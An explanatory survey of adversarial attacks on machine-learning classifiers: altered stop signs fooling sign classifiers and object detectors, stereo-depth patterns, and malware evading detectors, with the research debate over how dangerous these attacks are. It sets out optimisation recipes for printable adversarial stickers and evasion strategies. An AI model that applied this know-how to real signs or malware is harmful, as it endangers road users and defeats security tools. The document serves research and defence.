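# Public-safety consequences of adversarial misclassification, from stop signs to security classifiers

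## What adversarial misclassification is and how it can lead to harm

Adversarial misclassification occurs when a machine-learning model mislabels an input that someone designed to cause the error. The usual example is a road sign that a self-driving car misreads. Programs that screen email, files and network traffic have the same weakness. Researchers had shown how to get spam past machine-learning filters by 2004, almost a decade before the first well-known results on images.

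Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems film the road and use models trained on labelled images to recognise signs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph. The researchers added a faint pattern to the other, calculated for a particular neural network, and that network labelled it a yield sign. They wrote that an attacker could use such an image to make "a car without failsafes" behave dangerously. They altered a digital image, not a physical sign, and did not test the attack on a car.

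Before a program runs, a malware detector turns its file into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates from them whether the file is harmless or malicious. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing such detectors, describes each file with 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how random its bytes look, details of its digital signature and whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings of text. An attacker tries to alter a malicious program so that the detector classifies it as harmless. The alteration can be any size because nobody will look at the file, but the program must still run and do its damage.

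### Terms

Both models are classifiers, which assign an input to one of a set of classes. A sign classifier may have dozens of classes, and a malware detector has two. A car also needs an object detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. An attacker can therefore also make the system miss a real object (a hiding attack) or report one that is not there (an appearing attack). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible results for traffic signs as ignored signs, speeding and unexpected emergency braking.

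An adversarial example is the altered input itself, such as a picture or file. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It implies an attacker, so a detector that misses a snow-covered sign has made an ordinary mistake. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because only one wrong label is possible.

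What an attacker can do depends heavily on what they know about the model. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box tests show how badly a model can fail in the worst case, and black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

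Black-box attacks often rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer can require a larger change to the input than a direct attack does. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. They then tested adversarial examples made for one network on a network of the same design trained on the other half. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network, only 5.9% of the examples fooled the second. When they made the changes roughly half again as large, 43% did, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

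Papernot and colleagues exploited transfer by training a substitute model on a remote model's answers, making adversarial examples for the substitute and submitting them to the remote model. A network hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports rates of 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google, after only 800 queries to each. The researchers had created all three models through their own accounts on these services, so the targets were quite different from a detector that a security company maintains and monitors.

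A security classifier can let a harmful input through, which is called a miss, or block a harmless one, which is called a false alarm. Lowering the score at which a detector blocks a file reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malicious files when it is set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. At those rates, if a company checks 100,000 files a day and 100 are malicious, the detector would miss five or six of them and block about 1,000 harmless files. Few companies would accept that many false alarms, but allowing fewer would mean more misses, even before an attacker tries to mislead the model.

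### Why a small change can flip a label

The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. Suppose a malware detector has 1,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, and labels a file "malicious" if its score is above zero. An attacker has a file that scores 0.6 and changes every feature by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, so the detector labels the file "harmless".

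If the changes were the same size but in random directions, most would cancel out and the score would typically shift by only about 0.03. The effect of the worst direction also grows with the number of features. An image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 colour values. If the weights stayed at 0.01, changing each value by 0.0007, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital picture, would move the score by 1.0.

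In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If each of n features changes by ε and the average weight has size m, the score can move by up to εmn. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, although a person could still read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a neural network was right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but wrong every time after a far smaller change in a chosen direction.

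Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because engineers choose nearly linear designs to make training easier. An attacker can then use the network's gradient, which measures how fast its error grows as each input value changes, in place of the weights. The argument would also explain transfer, because if different networks trained for one task all resemble the same linear classifier, changing the input in one direction should fool many of them. When a deep network and a simple linear model both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

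The explanation assumes that a network is linear between an original input and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two inputs lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This counts against the theory as an account of deep networks, but the arithmetic for linear models still holds, and attacks based on the theory do work. Theoretical work continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which addresses the type of network most common in image recognition.

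Researchers usually state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε, which was 0.1 for each feature in the worked example, limits the size of the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) places this maximisation inside a second problem, in which the defender adjusts the model to minimise the worst-case loss. The paper argues that the defender must first specify exactly which attacks the model should resist. Security engineers use a broader specification, called a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

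The bound on the size of a change is useful because anyone can measure it, and because a small enough change cannot turn a stop sign into a different sign. Real attackers have no reason to stay within it. A vandal can cover half the sign, and a malware author can rewrite the program. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of solving an optimisation problem. A model that withstands every change within the bound may still fail against these methods.

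### From a wrong label to a crash

A wrong label can injure someone only if the car acts on it, and several steps come between the label and the action. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of security research on self-driving, describes the standard design as a chain of modules. Perception finds and follows objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. An error in an early module can disappear in a later one.

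The first obstacle for an attacker who alters a real sign is that they do not control the image that reaches the model. Distance, viewing angle, light and the limits of the camera all distort the pattern, so one that works in a digital file may fail on a roadside.

The object detector then has to go wrong repeatedly. It labels perhaps 30 frames a second, and the next module, the tracker, joins those results into a history for each object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes common settings under which a tracker adds an object after six frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without detection. To erase an object that is already being tracked, an attack must therefore succeed on every frame for two seconds. If frames were independent, an attack that worked on 90% of them would manage this less than once in 500 attempts. The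 attacker's true odds are better, because a sticker that works at one distance tends to work at nearby distances too. Even so, Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate above 98% and knew of no attack that reached it.

Tracking can also help the attacker. In recorded driving video, Jia and colleagues shifted an object's reported position for a few frames instead of deleting it, and the tracker carried the false motion forward. Attacking three frames this way succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks that only made the object vanish. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some commercial sign-recognition systems store a detected sign until the car has passed it. Against such a system, an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work whenever the system might detect it.

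The share of wrong labels can overstate or understate the danger. Whether errors affect the planner depends on their timing. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) combined film of altered stop signs with a simulated car that needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles an hour. One altered sign sharply reduced detection at 20 to 25 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the sign was being tracked before the car had to brake. A map that records the stop sign would give the planner another cue to stop. Errors that look minor can also make a planner fail. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) constructed inputs in a driving simulator that scored very well on standard measures of perception but still caused two planners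 to fail.

If the planner chooses the wrong action, a driver may correct it. In the partly automated cars that consumers can buy, the driver must watch the road and be ready to brake. At the next level of automation, the driver is allowed to look away until the system signals them to take over, but a model that misclassifies something with high confidence may not trigger that signal. Robotaxis have no driver who could correct the mistake.

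Whether the car's mistake causes harm also depends on other road users. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty crossing breaks the law but hurts nobody. With cross traffic, the outcome depends on speeds and on whether other drivers react in time. Braking hard for a nonexistent sign may be safe on a quiet street but cause a rear-end collision on a busy one. Shen and colleagues also count a milder harm, in which a false obstacle or a false red light keeps the car stopped and the road blocked.

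### From a wrong verdict to a security breach

A security product classifies files, messages or network traffic, and an attacker's first obstacle is altering this input so that it still works. NIST notes that methods borrowed from image research often produce files or traffic that could not exist, because changing one feature breaks another. A malicious program that no longer runs can't do harm, even if the product classifies it as harmless.

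Antivirus products seldom rely on one model. Joyce and colleagues explain that they combine signatures, which match known threats, with hand-written rules and machine learning, which are meant to catch new ones. If an attacker fools the machine learning model, a signature may still catch the file. But all the layers can fail together. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all initially passed as clean. When the products scanned the files again at least 30 days later, enough of them flagged each file for the researchers to label it malicious. The collection does not show how many of the malware writers were trying to mislead a machine learning model. It also leaves out any malicious file that every product missed again at the second scan, because the researchers labelled such files harmless.

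After classifying an input, the product releases it or blocks it. Some products can also refer it to a person. The phishing detector in NIST's example sent uncertain pages to human analysts, who could catch what the model had missed, but analysts don't see malicious pages that the model confidently classifies as safe. If a malicious file gets through, software that watches running programs may still stop it, limits on the user's account may contain it, and backups may undo part of the loss. A scan with new signatures may also find the file a month later, but by then an attacker could have stolen passwords or encrypted a company's records. False alarms also cause harm when they delay legitimate messages or stop programs that people need.

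Evidence is therefore needed on whether a fooled model makes a vehicle behave dangerously, whether anyone has attacked the public in this way, how the stakes differ between physical and digital systems, and whether the right remedy is a stronger model or a safer system around it.

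## The view that altered road signs endanger the public

Several researchers who developed attacks on road signs have warned that such attacks could kill people. They argue that someone with a colour printer could make a self-driving car run a stop sign, and that passers-by would mistake the alteration for ordinary vandalism. In less than two years, researchers went from altering digital pictures to fooling models with real stop signs filmed from a moving car.

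### From digital pictures to printed ones

The altered stop sign began as a hypothetical example. In February 2016, Papernot and colleagues released the first version of their black-box paper, titled *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*. They described an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a driverless car misclassifies it and fails to stop, "potentially endangering lives". They considered their attack more realistic than earlier ones because it needed no inside knowledge of the network.

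Their successful attack on MetaMind's network used handwritten digits. In a later version of the paper, they also attacked a network they had trained to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It mislabelled 64% to 69% of the altered pictures, although the researchers judged the changes hard for a person to see. The pictures were digital files, 32 pixels square, not physical signs.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images would still fool a network after being photographed. They made the images for Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped each image out of the photograph and gave it to the same network. They did nothing to make the images more likely to survive this process.

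Many adversarial images still fooled the network after being photographed. When the images were made with the simplest method, which shifted each colour value by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255, the network correctly labelled only 36.4% of the photographs, compared with four-fifths of the photographs of unaltered images. An attacker can also choose which image to alter. When Kurakin and colleagues used only images that had already fooled the network with high confidence as digital files, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%.

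More refined attacks did worse. One method, which built its pattern in many small steps, reduced accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but accuracy recovered to 60% after the researchers printed and photographed them. They suggested that the method relied on subtle details that were lost in printing and photographing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that even the simplest attack failed after printing. The attacks worked again when the researchers calculated them from the network's predictions for printed and photographed images, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who accounts for the printer and camera can therefore succeed with changes that people would hardly notice, at least on a sheet of paper.

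Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of their printed images to a phone app that used a different model, and the app mislabelled them. This demonstration used a few pictures, and their main tests assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network. They took all their photographs in normal indoor light with the phone pointed almost straight at the page, whereas a car approaches a sign from far away, often at an angle and in any weather.

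### Robust Physical Perturbations

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, designed a method for these conditions, which they called Robust Physical Perturbations. They revised the paper for a 2018 conference as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The method looks for one pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", in many different photographs of the same sign. In the conference version, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

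minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here f is the classifier and y* is the label the attacker wants. The first term, λ‖M·δ‖, penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A large λ gives a fainter pattern that is less likely to work. There is no fixed limit like the bound ε described earlier, so the pattern can be as strong as necessary if the gain in fooling the classifier outweighs the penalty.

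M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. Multiplying δ by M removes every change where the mask is zero. This keeps the pattern off the background, which an attacker cannot control, and can confine it to the shape of a few stickers.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. Suppose a printer could produce only black, with a brightness of 0, and white, with a brightness of 1. A mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while pure black would score 0 × 1 = 0. The penalty therefore pushes the pattern towards colours that will look the same on paper as on screen.

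The last term makes the pattern work under different conditions. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign at a particular distance, angle and light level, and Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to match that picture. J is a loss that gets smaller as the classifier's output approaches the attacker's chosen label. Suppose one pattern gives a loss of 0.1 at 10 feet but 3.0 at 40 feet, while another gives 0.8 at both. The first is better at 10 feet, but its average loss is 1.55, so the method selects the second.

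The last term is simpler in the 2017 version, which averages over real photographs without Tᵢ. For the conference version, the researchers added simulated changes in cropping, brightness and position. They kept the real photographs because they thought simulation alone could miss physical effects.

The team ran the method twice to find the best places for stickers. In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign, and the size penalty favoured changing as few pixels as possible. The changes clustered in a few small regions, where the classifier was presumably most sensitive. The researchers then placed rectangular masks over those regions and ran the method again, producing solid black and white blocks that they called abstract art. They also made two adjustments by hand. They printed the stickers on photo paper because white areas looked too dull on ordinary paper, and they enlarged the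 stickers because the colours blurred into their surroundings when the image was shrunk for the classifier.

### The tests on stop signs

The researchers found no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained one, LISA-CNN, on the LISA collection of American sign images. They used the 17 most common signs and 4,083 training images, and the classifier labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, which had a different design, on a larger German collection in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

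The researchers tried two kinds of alteration. A full-size poster, printed to look like a faded stop sign, covered the whole sign. Stickers covered only part of a real sign, either as the words "LOVE HATE" in the style of graffiti or as black and white blocks. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving test, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour. They filmed in a mostly empty car park, where a team member held the sign, and later ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

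The table gives the counts from the 2017 version, which match the percentages in the conference version. A success means the classifier gave the exact label the attackers had chosen, which was "speed limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "speed limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

| Alteration and classifier | Laboratory photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
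| Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (67%) | no test |
| Black and white stickers, LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Black and white stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

Both classifiers recognised an unaltered stop sign under the same conditions, so the alterations caused the errors. In the moving test, the stickers failed mainly when the car was within about five feet of the sign, which Evtimov and colleagues pointed out would be too late for a real car to brake. The team also made a classifier label a right-turn sign as a stop sign from 11 of 15 positions. In the conference version, they reported that one sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave oven as a phone in 90% of tests, so the method is not limited to signs.

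The classifiers assigned lower confidence to the wrong labels than to the right ones. LISA-CNN gave the unaltered sign an average confidence of 96.8%, but gave "speed limit 45" only 62.4% when the sign carried the black and white stickers. From one angle, the wrong label scored 37% and "stop" scored 31%. A car that ignored low-confidence labels might have rejected some of these errors, but it would then have had no reading of the sign.

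The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the picture, as it had when they calculated the pattern. A car must find the sign for itself and may frame it differently. For the conference version, Eykholt and colleagues repeated the test of the black and white stickers with partly random crops. The share of images given the wrong label the researchers had chosen fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. But a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whatever it mistakes the sign for, and the share given any wrong label was 90% for LISA-CNN and 100% for GTSRB-CNN.

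The team tested no commercial system, and tests on commercial cars came later. They trained both classifiers themselves and used full knowledge of each to design the patterns, and a person drove the car. They justified using full knowledge by arguing that engineers should prepare for the strongest attacker and that a real attacker might work out a close copy of a car's model by studying the vehicle. They left the rest of the car's control system outside the scope of the work. Evtimov and colleagues also considered whether a map of known signs would protect a car, but argued that maps go out of date and that roadworks and accidents bring temporary signs that no map contains.

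### From classifiers to object detectors

These tests involved only classifiers, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two common object detectors still recognised the team's signs. In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues responded with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which showed that new stickers could hide a stop sign from YOLO, a fast and widely used detector. In an article for general readers, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), four of the researchers wrote that the detectors found the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away. They warned that a self-driving car would not see such a sign, "possibly leading to a crash at an intersection".

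The full results followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they make many overlapping predictions about each scene. The second version of YOLO divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. If even one box contains a stop sign with enough confidence, the detector reports the sign. The researchers therefore changed the loss to the highest stop-sign probability in any box and searched for a pattern that pushed this below the detector's threshold, normally 25%. They also moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene during the search, because their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved. They favoured smooth patterns, which worked at greater distances than speckled ones.

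Researchers altered road signs with patterns designed to fool the YOLO detector, filmed the signs while approaching from 30 feet away, and counted the frames in which YOLO missed the sign. They then ran the same videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN, as a black-box test.

| Detector and alteration | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
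| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

For someone worried about public safety, the YOLO results matter most, because the detector missed the sign in most frames even outdoors. The Faster R-CNN results are much weaker. An attacker who used stickers without knowing which detector a car had would have hidden the sign in fewer than one frame in five. Eykholt and colleagues gave no miss rates for an unaltered sign, so the detectors might have missed the sign in some of these frames without an attack.

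The researchers acknowledged that they had tested the detector in isolation. They expected a real car to act on whichever prediction its detector made most often, and their attack had made most of YOLO's predictions wrong. None of these attacks reached the 98% success rate that Jia and colleagues considered necessary to erase an object already being tracked. But if a pattern hides the sign until the car is a few feet away, the tracker may not start tracking it until it is too late to stop.

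The team also tried an appearing attack, sticking printed patterns on an office wall and a cupboard. YOLO detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary and filmed from no more than 10 feet away. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended both kinds of attack to other objects, hiding cars as well as stop signs and making detectors detect people and traffic lights that were not there. Its main tests, conducted indoors, outdoors and on a real road, again used the stop sign. According to the paper, researchers often choose this sign because of its close connection with traffic safety.

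### Patterns that distort distance

Recent work has extended the concern from signs to a car's sense of distance. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses set slightly apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right image, measures the shift in pixels and calculates the distance:

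distance = focal length × gap between the lenses ÷ shift

Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.3 metres apart. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels will match almost as well. The software could then place the object 15 or 7.5 metres away.

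In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described an attack based on this weakness. A team led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi warned that hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind, and that a drone or robot might swerve or crash. A planner could act on a wrong distance like this one in the same way as on a wrong label.

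The researchers found the weakness in several sensors, in traditional matching algorithms and in AI models, so it is not limited to one manufacturer. A small pattern in the right place could be enough to cause the error. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can also cause it, and Rampazzi said the problem did not depend on "imagining a sophisticated attacker". A carmaker would therefore have reason to fix it even if nobody ever attacked a car. The team has also developed defences.

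Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the pattern. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simply repeated pattern hardly changed the result. The model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true figure was 7, so the researchers needed a more carefully structured pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture for a whole vehicle that makes it blend into the background when a model estimates depth, and reports that a texture made for one model could also fool others. Rampazzi's group has found comparable problems with thermal cameras. According to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026), heat sources can make systems with these cameras miss real obstacles or detect false ones, without anyone hacking the device.

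### Four reasons for concern

These attacks are easy to carry out once the pattern has been designed. Evtimov and colleagues needed only a camera and a colour printer to make their stickers, and sticking them on a sign would take little time or skill. Designing the pattern is harder, and in their experiments it required full knowledge of the classifier and some trial and error with paper and sticker sizes. One skilled person could do that work and share the pattern for anyone with a printer to copy. But this would make attacks easy for others only if a pattern designed for one sign and one model also worked elsewhere, which the team did not establish.

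The stickers also resemble ordinary graffiti, a disguise the researchers chose so that the pattern would "hide in the human psyche". People often see defaced signs, particularly in cities, and seldom treat them as an emergency. If they took the stickers for vandalism, the sign could stay in place for days or weeks. The researchers thought this a reasonable assumption, but they did not test it on members of the public and said that user studies might be necessary.

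A person can still read an altered stop sign, so human drivers would continue to stop and there would be no run of near misses to warn the authorities. Someone on the crossing road would expect a self-driving car to stop too. A passenger or safety driver would have no reason to suspect that the car had read the stop sign as a speed limit until it failed to slow down. Some newer attacks leave no visible mark. Many cameras record an image row by row, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, exploited this to put stripes on a sign that appear to the camera but not to people. They also proposed a defence.

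The last reason is that many cars may share one weakness. Cars with the same cameras and software are likely to misread the same sign in the same way, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 5,000 vehicles a day pass a stop sign altered with stickers, and one in 50 uses the vulnerable model. In 30 days, 3,000 such vehicles would pass the sign. Even if only one in 100 of them failed to stop because of the stickers, there would be 30 violations at a single junction, and an attacker could put the same stickers on other signs. These figures are illustrative. The most important is the share of cars that would fail to stop, which the stop-sign experiments described here could not measure because no model in them was driving a car.

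## The view that the stop sign is a misleading example

Some researchers accept that an altered stop sign can fool a classifier but doubt that this is strong evidence of danger on the road. In 2017, a group at the University of Illinois argued that the experiments had tested the wrong kind of model under the wrong conditions. New attacks overcame much of that objection within about a year. In 2018, researchers at Google and Princeton objected that anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over instead of altering it, an objection that better attacks could not overcome.

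### Signs seen from a moving car

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. They expected an adversarial pattern to work only within a narrow range of these, so a car that took a running majority vote over its video frames would still recognise the sign.

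To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard methods to calculate patterns that would hide the signs from the YOLO detector. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to photographing a full-size sign from a few metres away. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO found a stop sign.

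| Printed sign | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the three methods cut detection roughly in half. At 1.5 metres none of them made a difference, which Lu and colleagues took as evidence that distance destroys the pattern. But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. The team also calculated some coarser patterns for a sign classifier, and one set worked better from further away, reducing detection by 30% at half a metre and by 77% at 1.5 metres compared with unaltered prints.

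The team also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest, which the team attributed to ordinary error. They concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

Their attacks had a weakness, however, because they had calculated each pattern from a single photograph, whereas an attacker could calculate one pattern for many views at once. Within days, OpenAI published a demonstration, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% made a network recognise the cat again. He then calculated a pattern over random changes in size, angle and position, and the network continued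 to mislabel the cat under all of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) set out the method, which uses the same kind of averaging that produced the stop-sign stickers.

According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow thought the Illinois team's own results showed that the patterns "do clearly interfere" with the detector. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois researchers, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

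### Why detectors are harder to fool

Athalye and the team behind the stop-sign stickers had both fooled classifiers. The Illinois group considered the use of classifiers a serious limitation, because a car never receives a neatly cropped picture of a sign. The detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN had recognised the sticker team's signs about as well as real ones. The Illinois group suggested several reasons for this in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*.

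A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, often imprecisely. Researchers score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and often accept a score of at least 0.5. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but a third of its width too far to the left. The two boxes share two-thirds of one box's area and together cover four-thirds of it, so the score is exactly 0.5 and the detection counts as correct. A pattern has to survive shifts of this size to fool a detector, but not to fool a classifier that receives closely cropped signs.

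Resolution may also matter. The sticker team's classifiers worked on images 32 pixels square, so an attacker had few pixels to change, while each YOLO prediction drew on an area at least 64 pixels square. Detectors can also use a sign's surroundings. *Seeing isn't Believing* later supported this point. Outdoors, its patterns hid a stop sign from YOLO in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in 53% when it had one.

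Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. The sticker team wrote in a comment on *Three Paper Thursday*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that they had never claimed to fool object detectors.

### How later attacks answered the objection

The Illinois group soon managed to fool detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) calculated patterns from videos filmed while approaching stop signs, then printed three of them at full size and filmed them from a car. Two worked only occasionally. With the third and most extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby, even though the ordinary sign was smaller. Patterns confined to part of the sign mostly failed. The group concluded that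 detectors have a natural defence because they choose their own bounding boxes.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) produced a stronger result in *ShapeShifter*. They set up a real stop sign beside an altered one and drove towards the pair in a car park at 5 to 15 miles an hour. In three runs with different patterns, Faster R-CNN found the real sign in all 1,217 frames but recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in only one frame. Because it found the real sign beside the altered one, poor light or distance cannot explain the failures.

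But these patterns covered all the red of the sign, and the team had full knowledge of the detector. When they tried one pattern on seven other detectors, each still found the stop sign in at least 12 of 15 indoor photographs. A different pattern, designed to make the sign look like a person, hid the sign from three of the seven detectors in most photographs.

Majority voting also proved unreliable as a defence. *Seeing isn't Believing* reports that in road tests at 30 kilometres an hour, patterns hid a stop sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. Voting protects a car when an attack fails on most frames, but helps the attacker when the attack succeeds on more than half. Tracking objects across frames is a stricter test, but *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that carefully designed examples could still succeed.

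The Illinois group was therefore right about the attacks available in mid-2017 but too optimistic about what would follow. They also found that hiding a sign from a detector took large, visible changes, and that finding held up better. Eykholt and colleagues had chosen road signs partly because the signs' simple appearance makes changes hard to hide. Chen and colleagues expected people to notice their patterns but still recognize the sign. Yet *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial changes as imperceptible to people and "a huge risk" to automated driving, combining the invisibility of the digital attacks with the danger of the physical ones.

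### Five kinds of attacker

If working attacks are visible anyway, it is unclear why researchers should concentrate on invisible ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, whose early work had helped to start the field, raised this problem in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small bound, the ε described earlier. They asked which real attackers face such limits, but exempted from this criticism some work on spam and malware, where the attackers are real.

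They proposed classifying attackers by the inputs each attacker is free to submit. The table gives their five categories. The first example is the digital stop sign described earlier, and the other examples are theirs.

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A digital picture of a stop sign with a faint pattern added |
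| Content-preserving | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that seems ordinary to people | An innocent-sounding advert that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries the required content or does the required job | Spam that delivers an advert, or malware that still runs |
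| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Whatever gets a thief past the face recognition on a stolen phone |

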